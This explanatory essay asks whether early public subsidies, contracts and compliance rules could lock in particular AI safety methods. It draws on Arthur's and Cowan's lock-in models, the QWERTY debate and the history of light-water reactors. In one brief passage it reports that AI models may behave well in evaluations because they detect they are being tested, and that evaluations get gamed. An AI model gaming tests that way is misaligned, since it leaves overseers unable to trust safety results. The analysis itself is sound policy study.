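# How early subsidies and procurement could lock in particular AI safety approaches

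## What lock-in is and how public money or rules could cause it

Lock-in is a state in which people keep choosing one technology because they or others chose it before, even where a rival would serve them better. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to explain why some technical standards outlive the conditions that produced them. Railway track is a common example. George Stephenson, the English engineer who built some of the first modern railways, used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle. The economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that more than half of the world's railway routes now have that gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one.

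Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and lock-in is its strong form. Some writers use "lock-in" only when a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach, as *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, does. Economists mostly use it more loosely, to include cases where an alternative is still available but nobody has reason to adopt it.

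Governments have begun to fund AI safety research, write safety terms into their contracts and set rules for developers. They are doing this before anyone knows which safety methods will work for systems more capable than today's. Could this early support entrench a method that turns out to be worse than its rivals?

### Safety approaches and public instruments

A safety approach is a method for making an AI system behave acceptably or for showing that it does. Two of the main approaches shape the system during training. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give answers that those people, or a second model trained on their judgements, rate highly. In training on written principles, developers write down how the model should behave, and a model judges or rewrites draft answers against that text. Filters are separate programs that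 check what goes into a model and what comes out, and block what looks harmful.

The other approaches supply evidence. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

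There is a specific reason to doubt each of these approaches once systems get stronger. Human raters can reward only what they can judge. The effect of written principles depends on how the model interprets them. A filter has to catch harm in forms its designers did not foresee. Interpretability explains only parts of a model's behaviour, and the unexplained parts may be the ones that matter. A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "behaves acceptably" in a system that can be used for almost anything. A model may behave well in an evaluation because it detects that it is being tested.

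The broadest survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news account, the survey concludes that existing safety practices cannot keep up with the systems' growing capabilities. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the same survey, says that the gaming of evaluations complicates any test developers run before release. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

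A government has four main instruments for acting early:

- A grant pays for research without requiring a finished product.
- A contract buys a product or service, and the buyer can attach safety conditions to it.
- A purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a specification.
- A compliance rule obliges developers to do something whether or not the government is their customer.

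Compliance rules differ in how much they restrict developers' choice of method. A design rule requires a particular method, while a performance rule requires a result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. Many laws fall between these by offering a presumption of conformity, which means that a firm following a named standard is treated as complying with the law. A firm may use another method, but it must then show that it complies.

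### Arthur's model: how an early lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford University, supplied the standard account of how one technology can shut out another. He first circulated it as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The better-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), has more than 13,000 citations. According to Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, economists had tended to assume that markets choose the best technology, and Arthur's article made that claim conditional.

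Lock-in requires increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. One source of these returns is learning by using. In Arthur's example, supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once designs had flown. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns, because the good dam sites run out. A safety approach could resemble the aircraft, because each developer who adopts it would leave behind data, software and experienced engineers that the next developer could use.

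In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Each buyer's old equipment has worn out, so they must choose on arrival, and they then keep what they buy. R-buyers lean towards A and S-buyers towards B, and each arrival is equally likely to be either type. The figures below follow a table that Puffert adapts from Arthur, with the learning rate doubled.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
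|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | 10 + 0.2 for each past adoption of A | 8 + 0.2 for each past adoption of B |
| S-buyer | 8 + 0.2 for each past adoption of A | 10 + 0.2 for each past adoption of B |

At first every R-buyer takes A and every S-buyer takes B. What happens next depends only on A's lead, *d*, which is the number of past adoptions of A minus the number of past adoptions of B. S-buyers naturally prefer B by two points, but A's lead adds 0.2*d* points to its relative appeal. They therefore switch to A when 0.2*d* reaches 2, which is at a lead of 10 if ties go to the leader. From then on both types buy A, each sale widens the lead, and B never sells again. If B gets ten ahead instead, both types buy B from then on.

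Until one side leads by ten, each arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability. Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers. The expected lead never changes, so we can calculate A's chance of winning. Suppose A starts with a lead of *d* and wins with probability *p*. The walk must end at +10 or −10, so 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = *d*, and therefore *p* = (*d* + 10)/20.

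From a level start, A wins half the time. If a government buys five units of A before anyone else arrives, A leads by 5 and its chance of winning rises to 15/20, or 75%. Five purchases are few compared with the 100 it takes, on average, to settle the race from a level start. If the learning rate were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the barriers would be at 5, and the same five purchases would settle the race in A's favor.

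Early purchases can also make the technology most buyers prefer less likely to win. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, models the competition as a version of the gambler's ruin problem and covers the case where one type of buyer is more common. If 55 buyers in 100 prefer A, then A wins about 88% of the time when neither technology starts ahead. Five early public purchases of B cut that to about 65%.

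Undoing a lead costs far more than creating one. Suppose A is 50 buyers ahead. An S-buyer, who would otherwise prefer B by 2 points, now prefers A by 8 (0.2 × 50 − 2), so the government would have to pay a subsidy of 8 to get that buyer to choose B. An R-buyer would need 12. Subsidizing buyers until the lead fell below ten would cost about 246 on average, and A would still have a 95% chance of winning with its remaining lead of nine. Steering the first five buyers to A would have cost about 4.

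Arthur's advice to governments therefore depends on timing. Once a market has tipped toward one option, an ordinary small tax or subsidy has no effect, while a very large subsidy can tip the market toward the other. This leaves a government that wants a balance between the two on what he calls a razor-edge. If the government clearly favours one option, Arthur says it should "tilt" the process at the outset. Early support works the same way whether the favoured option is good or bad.

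Arthur's model has two limits when applied to AI safety. It describes technologies that displace each other, and safety approaches often do not. A developer can train an AI system on human feedback, put filters around it and evaluate it as well. These methods do compete for money, skilled staff and legal credit, so lock-in, if it occurs, is more likely to appear in how those are divided than in a method's outright disappearance. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from use level off.

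The other, more basic limit is that this symmetrical version does not show which technology is better, since R-buyers are happier if A wins and S-buyers are happier if B wins. Arthur's article has a second example, in which all buyers are alike, to show that the worse technology can win. A is worth 10 points to each of its first ten buyers, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on. B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten buyers. Every buyer chooses A, because A is worth at least 10 and B stays at 4 while nobody buys it. A hundred buyers of A collect 1,450 points in total, but a hundred buyers of B would have collected 1,750.

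Public money could help in that case. A subsidy of 6 to each of the first ten buyers and 3 to each of the next ten, 90 points in all, brings B to the stage where it can compete with an untried A. Early support for a slow starter is then a very good investment, but making it requires knowing the payoffs in advance, and nobody knows them for safety methods.

### Cowan's model: choice among technologies of unknown merit

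In his 1991 article "Tortoises and Hares: Choice among Technologies of Unknown Merit", the economist Robin Cowan removed the assumption that buyers know the payoffs. In his model, as later critics summarise it, each trial of a technology improves it, as in Arthur's model, and also reduces uncertainty about how good it is. The trouble is that people learn about a technology's payoffs only if somebody tries it.

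Lock-in can occur even without learning by using. For example, a buyer can use method A, which is known to succeed half the time, or method B, about which the buyer knows nothing. B actually succeeds 60% of the time. The buyer initially treats every success rate for B between 0 and 100% as equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior). After *s* successes and *f* failures, the buyer's estimate of B's success rate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). This is below one half exactly when failures outnumber successes, so the buyer tries B first and drops it for good as soon as that happens.

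Let *x* be the probability that the buyer drops B, the better method. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, and the buyer then drops B. With probability 0.6 the trial succeeds, which puts successes one ahead of failures. The buyer then drops B only if failures first draw level and then go one ahead, and each of these two steps has probability *x*. So *x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*², which has two solutions, 1 and 0.4/0.6. The second is the right one because a method that succeeds more often than it fails has some chance of staying ahead forever, so the buyer drops the better method two times out of three.

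Most of these losses come very early. The buyer abandons B after a single trial in 40 cases out of 100, and after three trials or fewer in about 50. Later results don't correct the mistake, because A goes on succeeding half the time, as expected, and B is no longer tried. The buyer can't get stuck with a worse method in the same way. If B succeeded only 40% of the time, the buyer would be certain to find out eventually. A rule of this kind reliably corrects overestimates of a new method but often leaves underestimates in place.

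Promising ten trials before any verdict would cut the chance of losing B from 67% to about 41%. This is the basic case for paying for trials of rival methods, but it does not remove the danger. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that when people choose one after another, look at the earlier results and think only of their own next choice, there is some probability that nearly all of them settle on the worse option. When the two options are close in quality, each halving of the proven minimum for that probability takes four times as many initial trials.

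Cowan's 1987 doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, models a far-sighted government as a central authority that picks the technology in every period to maximize expected value over the whole future. The authority does better by that measure than a free market of short-sighted buyers. But even with complete control, it can end up with an inferior technology, because further experiments with a method that has done badly eventually stop being worthwhile. Cowan's simulations also support the conjectures that stronger learning from use makes one technology take the whole market sooner and makes the winner more likely to be inferior. His case study was the light-water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate the world market for power reactors despite what he considered mounting evidence against it.

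The two-thirds example assumes that the buyer can easily tell successes from failures, which may not be true of AI safety. A method can pass every trial on present systems and fail on later ones, while a method that looks clumsy now may be the one that works on later systems. Even a long and fair series of trials may therefore not measure how well a method will work on future systems. Trials still provide some evidence, but a good record on today's models is weaker evidence than the same number of successes would be for an engine or a reactor.

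Spreading government support evenly is not necessarily the best policy, so it needs a justification like any other. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technological paths with uncertain harms. In that model, the best policy depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. Under some conditions there is a reason to put more research into the harmful path, contrary to the common intuition in favour of diversification. Gans studies harmful technologies, while Cowan studies useful technologies of unknown merit, so their results do not conflict.

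### What a government adds

In Arthur's model, five public purchases have the same effect as any other five purchases. A government can also impose a compliance rule, which changes how much each technology is worth to buyers. Suppose a rule makes B more troublesome to use and so lowers its value to every buyer by 1 point. S-buyers now switch to A when it leads by 5 instead of 10, while R-buyers don't switch to B until it leads by 15. From a level start, A wins with probability 15/20, the same chance it would get from five early purchases without the rule. A handicap of 2 points cancels the S-buyers' natural preference for B, and A takes the whole market from the first sale.

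If the government then repeals the rule, the result depends on the size of A's lead. With a lead of ten or more, A keeps the market without further help. With a smaller lead, A has to compete again. A method is locked in if people keep choosing it after the support stops, so the fact that a rule still requires it or a grant still pays for it does not by itself show lock-in.

Public support could lock in a method through several channels that are unique to it, or at least stronger there. There is little direct research on these channels in AI safety, so they are best treated as possibilities to look for.

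**Written tests.** A rule needs a way to check that firms comply, and the people who write the check have in mind the methods they know. As a result, a rule that appears to set only a level of performance can work like a design rule, favouring particular methods. For example, a rule might count how many harmful requests out of a thousand a system refuses. That test suits a filter well, but it gives a developer no credit for a proof about the system's behaviour or a new way of reading its internal activity.

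Tests can also be copied from one document to another. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) sets out how standard-setters could agree on which capabilities count as high-impact and on the components that lead up to them. Companies' safety policies and future laws could then incorporate the standard by reference. National bodies usually adopt the standards of the large international organisations. Shared standards let everyone measure the same thing, but they also repeat a single drafting choice in many places, and anyone who wants to change it has to persuade a committee. *Expert Assessment* uses the term "governance lock-in" for a comparable situation, in which regulators concentrate on AI's direct environmental impacts and overlook the rest.

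A rule creates work for auditors, who become good at checking one kind of thing. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) analyses a single user who gets better at a technology with practice. Switching to a superior technology means losing some of that expertise for a time, and the greater the technological leap, the greater the loss. The prospect of this loss can be enough to stop the user from switching. An inspectorate is in much the same position, but it also influences what everybody else uses.

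The same applies to whole organisations as to individual experts. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the codes and channels through which an organisation passes information to long-lasting capital equipment. An agency's forms, reporting categories and guidance are such codes. They were expensive to set up and work tolerably well, and adopting a new method that does not fit them means setting them up again.

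**Approved-supplier lists.** Public buyers often restrict themselves to firms that have already passed a vetting procedure, which is a sensible protection against bad suppliers. But a newcomer with a different method has no public customers until it is approved. Without customers it gains no experience, so its method stays less developed than those of the firms on the list, which makes approval harder to get. A purchase commitment can break this cycle if its specification describes the required result, but it reinforces the cycle if the specification describes the leading product.

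**Lobbying.** A firm has good reason to defend a rule it already meets, and even better reason to propose one, because the cost of compliance falls on its competitors. Puffert points out that path dependence often affects who wins and who loses, even where the economy as a whole does equally well either way. Arthur lists "a timely lobbying effort" among the small events that could decide between road and rail freight. The incentive is stronger than usual in AI because the firms that know most about safety methods are also the ones the rules would bind, and officials can hardly draft a technical rule without them.

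Expectations strengthen all of these. Arthur (1989) finds that buyers who correctly anticipate later buyers' choices can increase the tendency to lock-in. An official endorsement may therefore matter more than the money attached to it, because students, investors and toolmakers take it as a forecast and act on it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses such self-fulfilling beliefs in connection with AI, using the textbook example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. He also counts path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to become significant before or during the deployment of advanced AI.

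### The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued for decades that most stories of lock-in do not hold up when examined. They first challenged the most famous one, the economic historian Paul David's account of the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. In the mid-1980s, David argued that QWERTY became the standard through an accident of timing. Typing schools taught touch-typing on QWERTY machines first, so offices bought those machines, and more typists then learned QWERTY. According to David, the better keyboard that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s never had a chance.

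Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. The experiments that had shown a dramatic advantage for Dvorak were dubious. Other studies put the advantage at between two and six per cent at most, too little to justify retraining. Puffert, who is on the other side of the debate, reports these findings fairly but adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of the typing schools. QWERTY may well have won by accident, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the accident did much harm.

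Five years later, Liebowitz and Margolis generalised the point in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They separate three claims that people often confuse, and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax formats for home video recorders. If the two formats were equally good and chance decided between them, history mattered but nobody lost anything. This is first-degree path dependence. If Betamax later turned out to be better, but nobody could have known that when buyers chose VHS, the path dependence is second-degree. The outcome is regrettable and hard to change, but it was not an error given what people knew at the time. Path dependence is third-degree only if a better choice was both known and feasible, and people still failed to make it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error remediable, and in their view only errors of this kind should count as market failures.

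They also argue that such errors should be rare, because someone who knows of a better path can make money by leading people onto it. In Arthur's second example, everyone buys A and a hundred buyers forgo 300 points. If a firm owned B, it could pay the 90 points that the first twenty buyers need and recover them from later buyers through the price. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology, whereas patents, introductory offers and advertising are common in ordinary markets.

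The history of video recorders fits this account better than it fits the legend. Sony put Betamax on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but its small cassette at first held only one hour of tape. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977 with a recording time of four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. Sony lost its early lead because buyers could see the difference in recording time and cared about it.

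The way out of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe requires somebody who knows which path is better and can profit from that knowledge. Both conditions are weak in AI safety. Nobody yet knows which method will keep working in stronger systems. Developers publish many safety methods, so there is often no owner to subsidise early users. Much of the benefit of a safer system also goes to people who neither sell nor buy it, and who pay nobody for that benefit.

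Defenders of path dependence answered in similar terms. Puffert writes that the cases that interest them typically involve imperfect foresight, and David had argued as early as 1987 that lock-in matters because it may happen before the payoffs of the different paths are known. The dispute is partly about words. David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that nobody can put right at acceptable cost, while Liebowitz and Margolis consider such an outcome the best one available.

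Public agencies may have less reason than firms to correct a bad choice. A firm that backs the wrong video format loses money, but an agency that backs the wrong test may lose nothing, and an official who reopens the question takes on trouble for no reward. In a later dictionary entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and add, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." Grants, public contracts and compliance rules are at least partly nonmarket contexts, so the objection applies less strongly to public support for safety methods than to typewriters, though nothing in it suggests that public lock-in is common.

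It does set a fair standard of blame, under which a government has made a mistake only if it had a better option at the time. A government that supports the method favoured by the best available evidence has been unlucky if that method later proves inferior. In Cowan's model, the better option might be to gather more information before settling on a technology. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the model describes a failing that a planner could in principle reduce, but they are wary of taking this reasoning too far. Somebody can always claim that a neglected technology (they mention the electric car) would have flourished with more research, and no one can prove or refute the claim because the research was never done. To blame a government for failing to learn something, one has to name the trial it could have run, the likely cost and the reason to expect a useful answer.

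### The questions to put to each case

From the two models and the objection come four questions for any case in which a government supported one method early.

1. Was a rival shut out?

Showing that a method is locked in, and not just popular, requires a rival that people could have used for the same purpose and signs that the rival lost money, staff, customers or legal standing because of the favored method's head start. The best evidence comes from what happened after public support ended. One also has to ask whether public support caused the lock-in, since private firms can converge on a method without that support, as they did with training on human feedback.

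2. Was the rival better?

Arthur's symmetrical model leaves open whether the losing option would have been better, and the QWERTY story failed on that question. Answering it requires a comparison of the two options on the task that matters, preferably by people with no stake in the result. Even then, the comparison favors the winner, which has improved through years of use while the loser has not. For AI methods, the task that matters lies partly in the future, so a confident answer in either direction deserves suspicion.

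3. Could anyone have known that at the time?

In judging whether officials should have chosen differently, the record of the decision matters more than later results. Useful evidence would be a warning from contemporaries, a proposed trial that the government declined to fund, or test results that officials already had. Without such evidence, the outcome may still be regrettable, but it gives no reason to blame the people who made the decision. Their successors can still learn from the case if it shows that a modest trial would have been informative.

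4. What would switching have cost?

The cost of switching safety methods includes retraining, new tools, new tests and new approvals, plus the time it takes to change the rule if a compliance rule requires the old method. If the gain from the better method, over all the years people would use it, is smaller than that cost, keeping the old method is the right decision, however it came to be adopted. If the gain is larger and nobody switches, the next step is to find out who would pay for the change and who would benefit, because these are often different people.

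## Light-water reactors: naval contracts and civilian subsidies

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary ("light") water both cools the core and keeps the reaction going. The design was first developed to power American submarines. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that the US Navy's early purchases gave light water a lead that no other design could overcome, although it was probably not the best design for power stations. The case is useful here because it involved three public instruments: military contracts, civilian subsidies and licensing rules.

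Cowan reports that in 1955 engineers could name about 100 types of reactor that were not obviously impractical, and that in 1958 they were seriously considering about 12. By the mid-1960s, American utilities were ordering light-water reactors almost exclusively.

### How the reactors differ

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and slow neutrons do this best, so a material called a moderator slows them. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but also absorbs some, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more uranium-235.

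| | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium |
| Heavy water (Canada) | Water containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen | Heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Gas-graphite (Britain and France) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide gas | Natural uranium at first, enriched in Britain's later model |

Light-water reactors come in two versions. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure stops the water from boiling, and the hot water makes steam in a separate circuit. In a boiling-water reactor, the steam comes straight from the core.

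The three designs also fail in different ways, and none is the safest on every count. Light-water engineers most feared a broken pipe that let the water out. The reaction then stops because the moderator is gone, but the used fuel keeps producing heat and may melt the core (Rofer 2015, *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*). A gas-graphite core is much bulkier, and the graphite soaks up heat, so temperatures rise slowly if the cooling fails. But hot graphite can react with air, and an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale in Britain caught fire in 1957. Canada's heavy-water reactors use many separate pressure tubes instead of a single large vessel that could burst. But if the water in those tubes boils away, the reaction speeds up until the shutdown system acts.

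### From submarines to a power station

Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, had good reasons to choose water. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) gives two from scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be small enough for a hull, and naval engineers already knew how to work with water systems. Rickover also funded a rival reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which he preferred at first for its silent pumps and high efficiency. The water-cooled *Nautilus* put to sea in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* had leaks in its steam equipment and ran at reduced efficiency, and the navy eventually replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

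Rickover bought both designs, ran both and kept the one that worked better, which was close to ideal as a way to choose a submarine reactor. But the trial gave utilities little evidence about which reactor to choose, because a submarine engine has to be compact almost regardless of cost. Utilities need a cheap power station, and its size hardly matters.

Cold War competition then led the US to adapt the submarine design for civilian power. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US government wanted quick results from its reactors. In April 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, gave the naval programme a sodium-cooled reactor that General Electric had begun as a civilian power project. It became the prototype for *Seawolf*. A few years later President Eisenhower's administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft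 carrier, and Rickover proposed converting the work into a power station. According to Cowan, the AEC wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. The government was anxious to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and catch up with Britain, and Rickover's team could build fastest.

The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in late 1957. It showed that a civilian plant could run, and work on its fuel revealed that uranium oxide performs well in hot water. According to Touran, its capital cost was about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant, so it did not show that light water was economical. According to *Nuclear Power Needs Leadership, but Not from the Military*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the project also created political momentum and an industrial supply chain for Rickover's type of reactor.

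### Demonstration plants and fixed prices

Congress allowed private reactors in 1954, and from January 1955 the AEC invited utilities to build demonstration plants. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, describes the terms. In the first round, the AEC paid for research and supplied nuclear fuel for seven years. In the second, aimed at small public utilities, it paid for the reactors and owned them.

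The programme produced thirteen plants, including one that its owners finished with private money. Eight were light-water reactors. The other five were all of different types, so each rival design had only one plant to demonstrate it. The AEC gave up on the organic-cooled type in 1963, the year the plant at Piqua, Ohio, first sustained a reaction. The sodium-graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, had equipment failures, and the AEC dropped that design in 1964. The Fermi fast breeder near Detroit, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used, partly melted down in 1966.

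One light-water plant also failed: Pathfinder, a boiling-water reactor with an added steam superheater, never entered commercial operation. This did little harm to light water as a whole because other light-water plants were running, including the Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, which had cost 23% less than planned. A single bad result could end a design that had only one plant, much as the buyer in Cowan's model may abandon the better method after its first failure.

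The AEC narrowed the field further in August 1962, when it offered support for large plants that used proven technologies. In practice this meant light-water reactors, because Hallam was only just opening, Piqua and Fermi opened the following year, and the gas-cooled reactor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, did not open until 1967.

The decisive commercial step came in 1963, when General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. Under such "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer bore any extra cost. General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the AEC's figure of a year earlier. Westinghouse followed with similar offers. The two firms sold 13 turnkey plants by mid-1966, or 14 by a looser definition, and took large losses on them.

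The offers created the market that the AEC's subsidies had failed to create. deLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, counts six light-water orders in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 30 in 1967. Gillespie and colleagues find that utilities kept ordering without a fixed price, placing 44 such orders in the 18 months after the last turnkey contract.

These buyers had almost no operating results to guide them. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926 megawatts. By the time the first full-scale plants started up, utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of capacity. Plants begun in 1974 and 1975 cost 440% more, after adjusting for inflation, than those begun in 1966 and 1967.

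That cost increase fits poorly with the lock-in account, in which a technology gets better as people use it. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by a further 4%. If that is right, larger designs, construction delays and new safety requirements outweighed the savings. Light water's lead in the 1960s therefore seems to have sustained itself mostly by raising buyers' confidence. With each order, the next utility became more convinced that the technology was mature, and no full-size plant was yet running to show otherwise.

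### The spread to Europe

Britain and France had started with gas and graphite because they wanted plutonium for weapons and the United States would not supply them with enriched uranium. Cheap electricity had as little to do with their choice as with Rickover's. Canada could not get enriched uranium from the United States either. It had specialised in heavy water during the war and had plenty of natural uranium, so it continued to use both. All three countries based their civilian reactors on their earlier wartime or military work.

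France hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would spread its gas-graphite design across the continent, but according to Cowan, US subsidies to European buyers covered only reactor types already tested in the United States. Germany, which started late and could choose freely, compared an American boiling-water reactor with a British gas-graphite one for its first commercial-sized plant, at Gundremmingen. It chose the American design, with American enriched uranium supplied through Euratom. German utilities ordered two more light-water plants in 1964.

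By 1967 the French state electricity company, EdF, was lobbying openly to replace the national design, citing the fall in American costs. But the best-known evidence of that fall was the turnkey prices, which General Electric and Westinghouse had set below what the plants cost them. Cowan describes how European interest encouraged American utilities to believe in light water, and how the rush of American orders then reassured the Europeans. Neither side had results from large plants, so some of each side's confidence rested on the other's.

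France did switch, and then built many reactors to a standard pressurised-water design. A government could therefore leave a technology it had invested in heavily, at least when it was moving to the one everybody else was buying.

### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan's main evidence is the load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Up to 1987 the world average was 63% for light water, 63% for gas-graphite and 73% for heavy water. He also reports that power from Pickering, a heavy-water station in Ontario, cost about 75% as much as power from Zion 2, a light-water reactor in Illinois.

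These figures deserve some weight, because heavy water did better with far fewer plants and so less practice. But Cowan points out that the load factors are not adjusted for differences in regulation between countries. When he averages by country instead of by reactor, light water looks much better, largely because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, though it still trails heavy water. Heavy water's average also depends heavily on one Canadian utility, so it may partly reflect good management. The comparison of Pickering and Zion 2 covers only two plants, with different owners in different countries.

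Heavy water's later record is weaker. American light-water plants have run at around 90% of capacity for most of this century, while Ontario shut Pickering's four oldest reactors at the end of 1997 and restarted only two. These results do not refute Cowan, because light water had by then received decades more investment, but they show how much the comparison depends on the year chosen. Cowan admits that nobody can prove light water inferior, because that would require knowing how good the other designs would have become with the same money and experience.

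Gillespie and colleagues argue the opposite, that light water won on merit. They say it was the most economical and reliable technology in the AEC's experiments and demonstrations, and that the alternatives failed for engineering reasons. Early cost studies are consistent with this view. A 1954 survey that Cowan cites put electricity from a boiling-water reactor at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, from a fast breeder at 6.5, from a pressurised-water reactor at 6.8 and from a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3. Its author warned that even the largest of these gaps might lie within the margin of error. Officials who backed light water in the mid-1950s did not know of a design that was clearly better.

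The Soviet programme offers a partial check, since American subsidies did not reach it. deLeon reports that Soviet engineers developed at least six reactor types and demonstrated four before settling on two. One was the pressurised-water reactor. The other used ordinary water as a coolant and graphite as a moderator. Greater safety was one of its supposed advantages, but a reactor of this type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. A rejected design may be worse than the one chosen, and engineers can be badly wrong about which design is safe.

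Britain's experience is the strongest evidence that the rival designs had defects of their own. Its gas-graphite programme had an early lead, generous public money and a state-owned customer. In 1964 the government ordered a move to a more efficient type, and the atomic energy authority chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor over the American boiling-water design. Serious problems delayed construction. In 1973 the state generating board asked for permission to import American pressurised-water reactors, but the government chose another British design. In 1979 deLeon judged the whole effort a failure.

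The results behind that verdict may reflect poor organisation as much as a poor reactor. Critics at the time blamed the authority for putting all its research into one technology and for shutting out private industry. The advanced gas-cooled reactor also improved. Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s it looked better than other technologies in reliability and availability, so a fair judge would have reached opposite conclusions about it ten years apart.

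The AEC and the manufacturers committed to light water before most of the alternatives had operated, which is good evidence that rival American designs lost their chance early. Heavy-water reactors were plausibly better than light-water ones, but it is unproven that any of the other rivals were.

### What the contracts and the subsidies did

Only light-water reactors received many military contracts. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction, while General Electric and Westinghouse had built or begun only eight power reactors between them in the United States and Europe. The navy's contracts paid for pumps, valves, welding methods and trained engineers, and Cowan credits them with most of light water's head start.

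His account fits the pressurised-water reactor better than the boiling-water one. In Gillespie and colleagues' list of early reactors, the boiling-water type grew out of civilian experiments that the AEC ran in Idaho from 1953. Oyster Creek, which set off the rush of orders, was a boiling-water plant. Boiling-water reactors shared fuel, materials and suppliers with the naval design, so the navy's purchases helped them too, but Oyster Creek would not have been ordered in 1963 without the AEC's civilian research.

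The subsidies, through research money and demonstration contracts, gave the rival designs their only trials. But the same programme ended those trials quickly, and its 1962 round rewarded the design that was already ahead.

A subsidy that applied to every reactor design also helped light water, the leading one. In 1957 Congress limited what the owner of a nuclear plant would have to pay after an accident. General Electric and Westinghouse had told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection. By the lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues consider, the limit was worth about $14 billion up to 2005, more than the $12.7 billion that the AEC spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972 (both in 2010 dollars). The limit let utilities buy reactors sooner, when light water was the type that manufacturers had ready to sell.

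Funding alone was not enough to entrench a reactor design. From about 1968, Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor division and a former member of Rickover's team, devoted the division's resources entirely to a sodium-cooled breeder. According to Rofer, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, he did so without seriously consulting the national laboratories. The programme never completed its prototype at Clinch River, Tennessee, but it ended the laboratories' work on other designs and much of their research into loss-of-coolant accidents in light-water reactors. Rofer argues that this research might have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, though nobody can establish whether it would have. The damage to the other designs is clearer. Developers who have returned to molten-salt and gas-cooled reactors have to repeat much of the earlier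 work because the old data no longer meet modern standards.

### Licensing rules built around one design

American licensing rules did not create light water's lead, but they came to reflect it. The AEC issued the basic set, Part 50, in 1956, and regulators filled it in as applications arrived, nearly all of them for light-water plants. One rule, for example, limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get after a pipe breaks. This test suits a light-water reactor but has no meaning for a design that dissolves its fuel in molten salt. The developer of such a reactor had to request and justify an exemption, or describe the machine in terms that did not fit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in the 1970s, found the same problem in its security rules. Its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* on physical security concedes that the existing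 requirements "may not be appropriate" for small modular reactors and reactors that do not use light water.

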